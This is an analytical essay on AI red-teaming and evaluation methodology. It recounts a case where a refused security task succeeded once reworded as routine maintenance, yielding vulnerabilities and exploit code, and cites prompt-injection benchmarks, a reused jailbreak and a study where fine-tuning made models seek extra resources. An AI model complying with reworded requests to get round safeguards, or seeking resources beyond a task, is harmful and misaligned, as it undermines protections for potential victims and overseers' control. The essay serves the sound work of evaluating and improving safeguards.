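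The finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal came from researchers at Amazon. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed their report at Anthropic's request and describes it in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to check some code for security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary maintenance. Anthropic says the model identified several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone.

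This is mostly evidence about how the testers searched. Before launch, most of them had worked on offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware and compromising a target system. While looking for ways to complete those tasks, they could easily have missed a simple rewording that unlocks a milder one. They may also have found the rewording and not thought it worth reporting.

Whether the rewording counts as a breach depends on the criterion. Moussouris denies that it bypassed the safeguards, because defenders need models to do this kind of work. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale that generally rates a jailbreak as merely informational if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. The Amazon finding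 would probably get that rating. But the same document lists exploit development among the activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the exploit demonstration looks like a failure of the safeguards, even if it gave attackers no new ability.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered the company's non-citizen employees, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The withdrawal shows that officials took the finding seriously, but it is not evidence for or against any of the four assumptions.

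In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product, and repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The two sides were partly talking about different claims. The Amazon finding did not contradict the claim that no universal jailbreak exists. Anthropic had never claimed that no jailbreak of any kind existed, and its system card already described several narrow ones.

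The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The pre-launch null results came from tests of the old bundle, which did not include this classifier. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier handles other rewordings.

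Franco's later test used a much broader criterion, which covered ten categories of harm, including misinformation and insulting speech. The judges confirmed 620 of Fable 5's responses as harmful. This refutes the broader reading that nobody can jailbreak Fable 5, but it does not undermine Anthropic's claim about cyber jailbreaks, because results for exploit development and ransomware were near zero.

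### Why one breach can outweigh many null results

The claim that no breach exists covers every possible attack, so one verified breach disproves it for the system, tasks, attacker and judge that were tested. Finding no breach would prove the claim only if the testers were certain to find any breach that existed, and nobody can show that they were.

A breach has to be verified. Anthropic disputed Pliny the Liberator's claim, both over which combination of model and safeguards was tested and over what counted as success. Even a verified breach refutes only the claim it contradicts. For example, the two narrow jailbreaks from the public bounty show that Opus 4.8 with those safeguards can be broken, but they don't settle whether a universal jailbreak exists.

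Developers can protect a null result by narrowing the claim. "No universal jailbreak" is easier to maintain than "no jailbreak", and "no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks" is easier still. Focusing on the most dangerous kind of breach is reasonable, but developers should fix the definition before the test. Anthropic did this for universal jailbreaks, defining them in its system card at launch as those that unblock most or all cyber tasks. But it published the severity scale only after the Amazon dispute, so its probable rating of the disputed finding is less convincing.

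### Whether null results are worthless

A null result depends on four assumptions and can never prove safety, but it is still informative. If experts failed to break a system in a week, it might still have a breach, but an attacker would probably have to work harder to find it than in a system that experts broke in ten minutes. That extra work is enough to deter many attackers. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", which is a modest claim. Tests lasting a few days can check a claim like that, even though they can't check whether the system is unbreakable.

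The value of a null result depends on the testers' power and the stakes. A reduction from 50% to 29% may be enough for a company choosing a coding assistant if it can limit the damage from a breach. It would not be enough if a breach could help someone build a biological weapon.

Several null results can be much stronger evidence than one. If three teams each have a power of 60% and search independently, they would all miss an existing breach only 6.4% of the time, and three null results would lower the probability of a breach from 50% to about 6%. But if all three use the same techniques and miss the same things, the second and third results add nothing, and the probability stays at 29%, as it was after the first null result. A developer with the budget for one more test will therefore often learn more from a team with different methods than from more hours with the same team.

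## When a result carries over to another version or supports a comparison

A test result describes a system as it was when it was tested. Developers soon update the system, and buyers want to compare it with competing systems, so people often use the result to judge a different version or system.

### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make comparing attack success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence means the quantities the two rates are meant to estimate are comparable, so that a difference between them would support the claim someone wants to make. Measurement validity means each measured rate accurately reflects the quantity it is meant to estimate.

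For two systems, A and B, the measured difference is made up as follows:

ASR(A) − ASR(B) = [α(A) − α(B)] + [bias(A) − bias(B)] + chance

Without conceptual coherence, the difference between the two αs is irrelevant to the claim, even if the tester measures it well. The biases in the two measurements may also fail to cancel if the comparison lacks measurement validity. Confidence intervals and larger samples address only random error, so they don't fix either problem.

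Chouldechova and colleagues imagine doctors comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one. The new treatment would tend to look better even if it made no difference, because fewer patients die in two years than in three. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response is the same kind of mistake.

Testing two systems with the same prompts and the same judge does not guarantee a valid comparison. The testers may have allowed different numbers of attempts or left different safeguards on, in which case the two success rates estimate different things. The judge may also make different errors on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured attack success falls as models write longer outputs, plausibly because the judge's error rates vary with length. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges favour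 their own writing.

### Opus 5 and its rivals

The system card for Claude Opus 5 compares models from several companies on a prompt injection benchmark drawn from a public competition. All the models used extended thinking and faced the same 1,130 attacks.

| Model | Developer | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
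| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public endpoints, which may have safeguards. Any safeguards on those endpoints should favour the rivals by lowering their models' rates in the table, so they can't explain why Claude's rates are lower still.

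The choice of attacks is a bigger problem. Anthropic kept the competition attacks that transferred well between the target models, so the benchmark mainly tests weaknesses that many models share. A model with an unusual weakness would look safer on this benchmark than against an attacker who had studied that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was itself a target in the competition, so some of the attacks may have been written to beat it, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's results are not directly comparable. Any model that closely resembles a target could have the same problem to a lesser degree.

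The table shows that these attacks succeed much less often against Claude models without added safeguards than against the other companies' public services, but not which model would best withstand an attacker who adapts to that model. It also can't be used to rank the other companies' underlying models, because Muse Spark's lead over Sol might come from a filter on one endpoint. The small gaps between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, and between Sol and GPT-5.5, could easily be due to chance, since there were only 28 scenarios.

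Even among Claude models, the ranking depends on the tasks and the attacker. The next table shows the benchmark alongside Anthropic's three tests with adaptive attackers, all run with thinking on and no added safeguards. The last three columns give the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Competition attacks, within 15 attempts | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
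| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Sonnet 5 is the most robust of the four models in coding and in the browser, but the least robust against the competition attacks. Opus 5 beats Opus 4.8 in every column, which is good evidence that it is more robust, although the size of the improvement in coding is uncertain. Anthropic optimised the coding attacker against an earlier set of models and then used it on the latest ones. If the earlier set included Opus 4.8, part of the coding gap exists because the attacker was tuned to Opus 4.8's weaknesses and not to Opus 5's.

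### Checking a system after an update

Comparing two versions of one system is easier than comparing competing systems, because a single tester can usually keep the tasks, attacker and judge the same. Few developers have the resources to repeat every test after every change, but they can combine several less demanding checks.

| Check | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Repeats prompts and attacks that caused earlier failures | New weaknesses, and old ones in a new form |
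| Fresh test | Uses new prompts, or lets attackers adapt to the new version | Attacks that the testers do not think of |
| Null test | Samples the unchanged version twice to measure noise | Noise that arises only when the versions run in different places |
| Equivalence test | Checks whether the difference fits inside a margin set in advance | Changes in settings or categories outside the test |

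Chishti and colleagues propose that customers run their own regression tests, with a separate threshold for each kind of risk. A company with a coding assistant might require a pass rate above 95% on database code, valid formatting every time and no security violations. If a new version misses any threshold, the company reviews it before adopting it. Separate thresholds matter because a new version can do better on average but fail at things the old one did well. Researchers call these failures negative flips.

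Choosing the thresholds is harder. Chishti and colleagues set theirs by intuition, and results also vary by chance from run to run. A model that breaks the required format on average once in 1,000 requests would miss a 100% threshold on 200 prompts about 18% of the time, even if an update had changed nothing.

Regression tests become less informative, and fresh tests more useful, once a developer has worked on the known failures, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5.

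*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures how much results vary when the model stays the same. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them about other matters, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed. Each version answered every question twice. On the questions about resources and influence, the two sets of answers from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point gap between two versions on this test would be little evidence of a real difference.

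A null test has to include every source of noise in the real comparison. Kaplan ran some versions on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A null test that compared two samples from the same server would not have shown this variation.

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge matters less when the same judge scores both versions, because its biases cancel. If its true and false positive rates are the same for both versions, the formula for judge error gives

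measured change = (TPR − FPR) × true change

The measured change is then in the right direction but too small. In Kaplan's medical test, the judge caught 77% of known harmful answers and raised no false alarms on correct ones. If those rates held for the models' own answers, a measured rise from 0% to 54% would correspond to a true rise to about 70%. This reasoning fails if the update alters the style of the answers in a way that changes the judge's error rates. Kaplan notes that it also fails if the change involves only kinds of harm the judge misses.

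### A pass with reasoning on

In Kaplan, a finding of "no change" held when the models reasoned before answering, but not when reasoning was off. One version of Qwen had learned from medical advice that was 75% harmful, and a control version had learned only from correct advice. With reasoning on, the first version gave the desired answer to the questions about resources 1.2 points less often than the control, and an equivalence test put the two within 3 points of each other. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points.

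The equivalence result held in the setting Kaplan tested, but not for the same weights with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. This result comes from a single model, because Llama has no reasoning phase, and the effect may differ in size in larger models.

An average over many kinds of behaviour can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, even though two of them shifted clearly.

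### Whether a one-point change is real

Suppose a safety test has 1,000 independent prompts. The old version fails 30 of them and the new version fails 40, so the pass rate drops from 97% to 96%. If each version had received its own set of 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, where a negative number means an improvement.

A paired test, with the same prompts for both versions, gives a more precise answer. Say that 20 prompts fail on both versions, 20 fail only on the new one and 10 fail only on the old one. The standard error of the drop is

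√(20 + 10 − 10²/1000) / 1000 ≈ 0.55 percentage points

and the interval narrows to between −0.1 and 2.1 points. That still includes zero, so the tester cannot quite rule out that nothing has changed.

To estimate how much of the change between versions could be noise, the tester runs a null test, which repeats the evaluation on the old version. Between the two runs, 27 prompts change from pass to fail or the reverse. The gap in total passes between two such runs has a standard deviation of √27, or about 5 prompts, so chance alone would produce a gap of 10 or more about 7% of the time.

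Running each version ten times would reduce this noise to about 0.16 points. If the average drop were still 1 point, the new version would almost certainly be worse on these 1,000 prompts. Repeated runs add no new prompts, so they can't show whether it is worse on the wider task distribution. Kaplan calculates that a change must be at least 2.8 standard errors, about 1.5 points here, for a test to detect it at least 80% of the time. The tester would need about 2,300 prompts to detect a 1-point drop that often.

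The tester may care more about whether the change is small enough to accept than about whether anything changed. The 90% interval for the drop runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points, so the versions count as equivalent with an equivalence margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1 point. Someone who sets the margin after seeing the result can choose either answer. Kaplan used 5 points as a reference but acknowledges not having fixed it before the measurements.

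Comparing versions that rarely fail takes a much larger test. Kaplan estimates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. In Anthropic's graphical-interface test of Opus 5 with thinking turned off, the attack success rate was 0.39% without safeguards and 0.43% with them. The difference was one success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly treats it as noise.

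### Known failures and known passes

An earlier version's failures can predict a new version's behaviour well. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. The model blocked every harmful request they made directly. But a jailbreak shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, succeeded unmodified 100% of the time in all the domains they tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They estimated that an attacker would need about 15 minutes of effort.

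This old failure would have been better evidence of whether V4-Pro would resist misuse than the model's perfect score on direct requests. That score was accurate, but it applied only to people who don't try to get around a refusal.

Failures also tend to outlast passes for a logical reason. The claim that some attack works carries over if even one known attack still works, but the claim that no attack works carries over only if every attack keeps failing. For example, if an update leaves each of five known jailbreaks with an independent 30% chance of still working, at least one survives 83% of the time. If 200 attacks failed against the old version and each has an independent 1% chance of working against the new one, at least one succeeds 87% of the time. These probabilities are invented, and real attacks are not independent, since one fix may stop many of them.

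A known failure is weaker evidence that another model will fail when the developer has fixed the weakness or when the failure comes from an unrelated model. Anthropic chose the 1,130 competition attacks because they transferred well, yet single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time. The DeepSeek result is one case, so it does not show how often jailbreaks survive an update. Jailbreaks seem most likely to survive when the new version inherits much of the old one's training and nobody has worked on the weakness.

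A known failure is also quicker to recheck than a pass. A tester can try an old jailbreak on a new version in minutes, but confirming that the new version still passes requires capable attackers to search again. A failure in an open-weight model has longer-lasting consequences, because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### The precedent of Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products such as operating systems, network devices and chips. Participating countries recognise one another's certificates. Certifiers have long had to deal with products that change after testing.

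A certificate applies to a "target of evaluation", which is similar to a target bundle. Common Criteria (2022) defines it as a set of software, firmware or hardware, possibly with its guidance documents. The target can be part of a product, but then the evaluation may not be presented as covering the whole product. A document called the security target defines the target's boundary and lists what its environment must provide. The guidance may permit only one configuration, or a few that don't differ in ways that matter for security.

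Under the evaluation methodology in Common Criteria (2022), the version in the developer's test plan should have the same unique reference as the version under evaluation, and the plan should describe the configuration in enough detail for others to reproduce it.

Evaluators also grade the attacker as Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. Guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rates an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment it takes. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, uses the evaluation level AVA_VAN.2 as an example. A product that passes at this level should resist attackers with Basic potential, but the evaluation does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators report to the authority any remaining weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker,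 one grade above the tested level, could exploit.

The Common Criteria Development Board's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out what to do when something changes after a product is certified. If the product itself changes, the developer usually describes the effects in an impact analysis report, and the certifying authority decides whether the change is minor or major.

| What has changed | Procedure | Who does most of the work | Outcome |
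|---|---|---|---|
| The product, in a minor way | Maintenance | The developer | The existing certificate also covers the new version |
| The product, in a major way | Re-evaluation | An independent evaluator, who reuses earlier results that still apply | A new certificate if the product passes |
| The attacks, but not the product | Re-assessment | The original evaluator, who updates the vulnerability analysis | The authority updates the certificate's validity |

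Maintenance gives no assurance against attacks discovered after the certificate was issued. AI developers could usefully adopt this distinction, because an unchanged model can become easier to break as attackers improve.

CCDB offers no fixed method for telling a minor change from a major one. A change to a small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on security, and a bug fix can be either minor or major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. IPA, the agency that publishes guidance for Japan's scheme, therefore tells developers to check the total change since the original certification as well as the latest change. The same applies to equivalence tests, because a developer who compares each version only with the one before could accept ten 1-point drops under a 2-point margin and end up 10 points below the version that passed the full evaluation.

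These rules have since been revised. According to CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the Swedish scheme now follows a February 2024 edition, and it still distinguishes maintenance from re-evaluation.

### Where the analogy fails

Impact analysis works because conventional software has parts with known functions. At some levels of Common Criteria, evaluators check that the tests cover every subsystem in the design and the interactions between them. A language model's weights have no such design to check against. Kaplan's fine-tuning on harmful medical advice made the models more likely to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests, although neither behavior is related to medicine. A developer judging by the topic of the data could easily have classed the change as minor. Impact analysis is better suited to the ordinary software around a model, though changes there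 can also have surprising effects, as when the map-reduce scaffold dropped the answer options.

The procedure also depends on someone reporting the change. A provider may update a hosted model without telling its customers, who then have to detect the change before they can ask whether it is minor.

Grading attackers is harder too. An attack that took an expert a week to develop might start with a high rating for time and expertise, but once someone posts it online, an unskilled user may need only minutes. The product's resistance then falls sharply even though the product hasn't changed. Evaluators can re-assess the product in such cases, but they would have to do so often.

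AI products also change faster than this system is designed to handle. Under the 2021 rules, maintenance can generally continue for up to two years after certification, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5 in July.

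## How to record and state the conditions

Common Criteria calls for a test plan detailed enough for others to reproduce the configuration. A sentence such as "the model resisted 99% of attacks" gives them almost none of the detail they need. Suppose the sentence comes from a company that makes an email assistant called Postbox. The company made 4,000 prompt injection attempts on Postbox, 40 succeeded, and the marketing department published the 99% figure.

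### Ways to check a result

Someone who doubts the 99% could rerun the test with the same code, tasks, attacker and judge on the same target bundle. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) call this "reproducibility" in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. A rerun needs the most detailed record, down to exact files and software versions, and a snapshot that still exists. It also needs a tolerance for the number of successes, which will vary by chance. If the attempts were independent, a second run on an unchanged Postbox could easily produce from about 22 to 58 successes.

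A rerun also repeats the first team's mistakes. If the judge missed some leaks, it will probably miss them again. In an independent repetition, another team writes its own tasks and code to the same specification. That team doesn't need the original files, but it does need precise definitions of the tasks, the attacker, the budget and the success criterion. Gringras asks for this kind of check on the scaffold experiment because Opus 4.6 helped build the test software and was also one of the models tested.

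Another team could instead test the same conclusion by a different method, such as hiring human red teamers or looking for leaks in Postbox's real traffic. They would need the original record to give the exact conclusion and the results that would count against it. If the two methods agree, the conclusion no longer depends on the quirks of one test. If they disagree, each result may still be correct for its own conditions, and comparing the two records shows where to look for the cause.

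Sharing code as well as data seems to make studies easier to reproduce. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports at least partial success in reproducing six of seven studies that shared both, but only five of 15 that shared data alone. With so few studies, the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.06). Attempts to reproduce research on commercial models have been less successful. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 69 studies and found only five fit to attempt. The researchers partly reproduced two of the five and failed to reproduce the other three. Missing files and withdrawn models were among the obstacles.

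### How often the conditions are missing

The date of a test takes seconds to record, and it matters because a hosted model's name may refer to different weights a month later. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of scholarly works for papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. They had a language model look for the test date in the 4,766 papers with usable full text and told it not to accept submission or publication dates. Only 18.4% of these papers gave a test date.

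Those papers measured how well models perform applied tasks, so the figure does not directly apply to safety evaluations. Practice also varies between journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit in which 50.9% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the date.

Missing dates also weakened the study itself. It measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time of the test, but the test date often had to be estimated. Across 12,668 papers, the median lag was 10.45 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model included in the index, it was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose newer models, so the estimated dates may not explain the whole difference.

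Other basic conditions are missing about as often. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. Dong and colleagues examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found 56,359 mentions of closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Of those mentions, 14% identified an exact snapshot. In the software engineering review, 29 of 85 articles gave the temperature, and eight did not name the model used.

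### A record for one test

The table gives a complete record for the imaginary Postbox test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | Instructions hidden in an email do not make Postbox send confidential data to an attacker |
| Snapshot and dates | orrin-3-2026-08-20, through its developer's API; 5 to 9 October 2026 |
| System prompt and settings | Prompt version 12, stored in full; thinking on; temperature 1; up to 50,000 tokens per attempt |
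| Scaffold and tools | Postbox 4.2, with the exact code version; can read, search and send email; no web access |
| Safeguards | Injection filter version 7 on; account suspension off |
| Task source and sampling | 411 tasks, drawn at random from 2,600 that consenting customers gave Postbox in August |
| Exclusions | Tasks with attachments or in languages other than English, before the draw; 11 tasks that Postbox could not finish even without an attack, after it |
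| Attacker's access | A program that sees Postbox's replies and whether each attack worked; it has no information about how the filter works |
| Adaptation and budget | Revises its attack after every attempt; ten attempts and about $2 per task |
| Scoring of repeated attempts | A task counts as breached if any of the ten attempts succeeds |
| Success criterion | A planted confidential file reaches the attacker's mailbox; drafts and blocked messages do not count |
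| Judge and error rates | Mailbox checker 1.3; reviewers confirmed all 40 successes and found no missed ones in a random 1,000 of the 3,960 failures |
| Result and uncertainty | 40 of 4,000 attempts (1%); 28 of 400 tasks (7%, 95% interval 5% to 10%) |
| Known gaps | No human attackers and no other kinds of harm; nobody checked for evaluation awareness |
| Changes that void the result | A new snapshot, system prompt, tool or filter version; a newly published attack that beats the filter; otherwise the result expires on 9 April 2027 |

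The 99% and the 7% describe the same run. The first figure counts attempts and the second counts tasks.

The judge's entry adds some uncertainty that the 5% to 10% interval omits. The checker missed no successes among 1,000 failures, so by the 3/*n* rule we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of the attempts it marked as failures were really successes, or a dozen in 3,960. If each of those was on a different task with no recorded success, the number of tasks with at least one success would rise from 28 to 40, or 10%.

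After a new snapshot, the October result would still be true of the old system, but the company could no longer quote it for the product it sells. Writing the last row before the test makes it harder to dismiss a later update as too small to matter. A newly published attack belongs in that row even though it changes nothing in Postbox, because the October attacker could not have used it.

Testers also need to link the parts of a record to each other. Gringras saved both the results and the requests sent to a second model that rechecked the judge's labels, but did not store the request IDs with the results. For 905 results, more than one saved request could have produced the label, and nobody can now tell which one did.

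### The rewritten claim

With the record in hand, the marketing department could publish this instead:

> In October 2026, an automated attacker with ten attempts per task got Postbox 4.2, with its injection filter on, to leak a planted file in 28 of 400 English-language email tasks (7%, 95% interval 5% to 10%).

The company can still add that 99% of individual attempts failed, as long as the 7% stands beside it. Even the new sentence does not support any of these conclusions:

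- An attacker with 100 attempts per task would do no better. The program stopped at ten.
- A skilled person would do no better than the program. No person tried.
- Postbox protects data when it opens attachments or works in French. The tasks included neither.
- Hidden instructions cannot make Postbox send fraudulent messages to a customer's contacts. The success criterion covered only a leaked file.
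- The underlying model resists prompt injection in other products, which may have different tools and no filter.
- About 7% of customers will lose data. That depends on how many of them attackers target, and how.
- Postbox is safer than a rival whose maker reports 97%. The rival may have faced a stronger attacker.
- Postbox is safe enough to use. That also depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much risk the customer accepts.

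### STREAM and three model reports

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria concern which threat a test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how the model and people performed on it, and how the developer interprets the results.

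A report can meet every STREAM criterion and still describe a poor test, because the criteria cover only the quality of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues also note that even a very detailed report may not allow replication if the test used a private version of the model or a private scaffold.

The Postbox record would meet many of STREAM's criteria on the tested system and the scoring, but it doesn't state which results would change the company's conclusion. Without that statement, the company could have called 2%, 7% or 15% acceptable after seeing the result. STREAM has no criteria for an attacker's access or the number of attempts allowed, because its first version leaves out red teaming.

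Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. The unmet criteria included giving example questions, fully describing how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what would falsify the conclusions.

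Reports on individual tests fell well short of this combined best. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not see that the model outscored human experts on three of the six tests.

In another case from the comparison, a test's format hid a difference between models. According to the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they chose one answer from several. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so readers had little reason to think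 the format mattered.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and deciding whether a report met a criterion took judgement. As a check, two people usually scored each test separately, and the companies could object before publication. The researchers chose unusually detailed reports, all published before STREAM. Their findings therefore describe some of the better reporting of spring 2025 and are weak evidence of how developers have reported since.

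### Matching the record to the claim

Evaluators make different kinds of claims, and OpenAI argues in its playbook of May 2026 that each kind needs its own set-up and evidence.

| Claim | Suitable test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of a given kind | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build | Scaffold, tools, effort and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
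| Safeguard: the protections withstand a given attack | The strongest credible attack by the assumed attacker, within a set budget | The behaviour tested, safeguard settings, attack strategy, scaffold and budget |
| Comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared scaffold or a fixed set of them | The shared conditions, the cost and the known limitations |

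A test can be suitable for one claim but misleading for another. Using the same simple scaffold for every system makes a comparison fairer, but it may understate what each system can do. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the important parts available. If a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, OpenAI wants evaluators to report it as a lower bound on the capability.

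Postbox's 7% result supports a safeguard claim. Ten attempts by a program reasonably test whether Postbox withstands low-effort automated attacks, but a claim that it withstands experts would require a test with a stronger attacker. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts built a custom scaffold that kept their jailbreak working through long tasks. With simpler prompting, they could have missed how severe the attack became. But OpenAI warns that a test with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

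The playbook ends by listing what a report should contain: the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the result, and the checks for problems such as reward hacking and evaluation awareness. If those checks confirm a problem, the report should explain how it affected the score. The list has no separate entries for test dates, statistical uncertainty or the judge's error rates, all of which the Postbox record includes. OpenAI also leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment.

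OpenAI, which has an interest in how others test its models, suggests its own coding agent, Codex, as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding systems. A scaffold built by one competitor may work best with that competitor's models, so a fair comparison should include at least one other scaffold.

### Official guidance

Most official guidance on evaluation reports is voluntary and concerns automated benchmarks, so it only partly fits a test like Postbox's. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, released in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) outlines the draft's three reporting practices: analyse uncertainty, share the evaluation's details and data, and qualify the claims. Evaluators should consider publishing results for individual test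 items as well as totals, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times and report how much the outcomes vary. This variation matters to users because two systems with the same average can fail differently, and failures that always occur on the same tasks are easier to fix than unpredictable ones. NIST has since released a separate draft on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

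*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice on record-keeping. The network's members are nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all relevant settings. They should also record whether safeguards were on, and label each run so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final test. The network also advises them to adjust prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results from another. For Postbox, this would rule out tuning the filter on the 400 tasks before the final run. The guidance does not cover red teaming or how to interpret results.

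According to the same document, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to show that their evaluations are internally valid (they measure what they set out to measure), externally valid (the results generalise to real conditions) and reproducible (others can obtain the same results). External validity would be the hardest of these for Postbox to demonstrate because its attacker was a program, although its tasks came from real customers.

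ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department for the same network, applies to all kinds of evaluations. It recommends that evaluators state at least the purpose, the method, the exact system and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. The Postbox record has no entry for conflicts of interest and should include one stating that the company tested its own product.

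A developer could follow much of this guidance and still test only one configuration. Gringras points out that neither NIST AI 800-2 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to repeat safety tests with different scaffolds and answer formats.

### Secrecy, vanished models and unread records

A published record can help attackers, which is a serious concern for working attack prompts and test questions about weapons. But they would gain little from most of the Postbox table, such as the test dates or the temperature. ISED recommends deciding what to share by audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes could see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer would get the full details of any weakness. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave out sensitive details if an independent third party receives them and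 provides a statement for the report.

It is harder to decide who should be told about known gaps in testing. If the company announces that nobody tested attachments, attackers learn where to look, but customers need to know this to decide whether to let Postbox open attachments. The company could avoid this problem by testing attachments, or disabling them, before it publishes.

Test questions that become public can also end up in training data and inflate later scores. ISED therefore suggests withholding a large part of each test set, and Reed and colleagues argue that even one published example helps readers understand a private test. Outsiders cannot rerun a test whose tasks are withheld, so an independent body would have to hold the tasks and run the test for them. Readers would then have to trust that body, which seems better than trusting the developer alone.

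Even with a perfect record, researchers cannot rerun a test on a closed model that its provider has shut down. Dong and colleagues report that, by June 2026, 34.3% of the 20,575 papers that used closed models from the three big providers had used at least one that was no longer available. For 1,348 papers, none of those models were available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in one study had stopped answering queries by 17 August 2026. One of the ten was Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public, so other researchers can still run it themselves.

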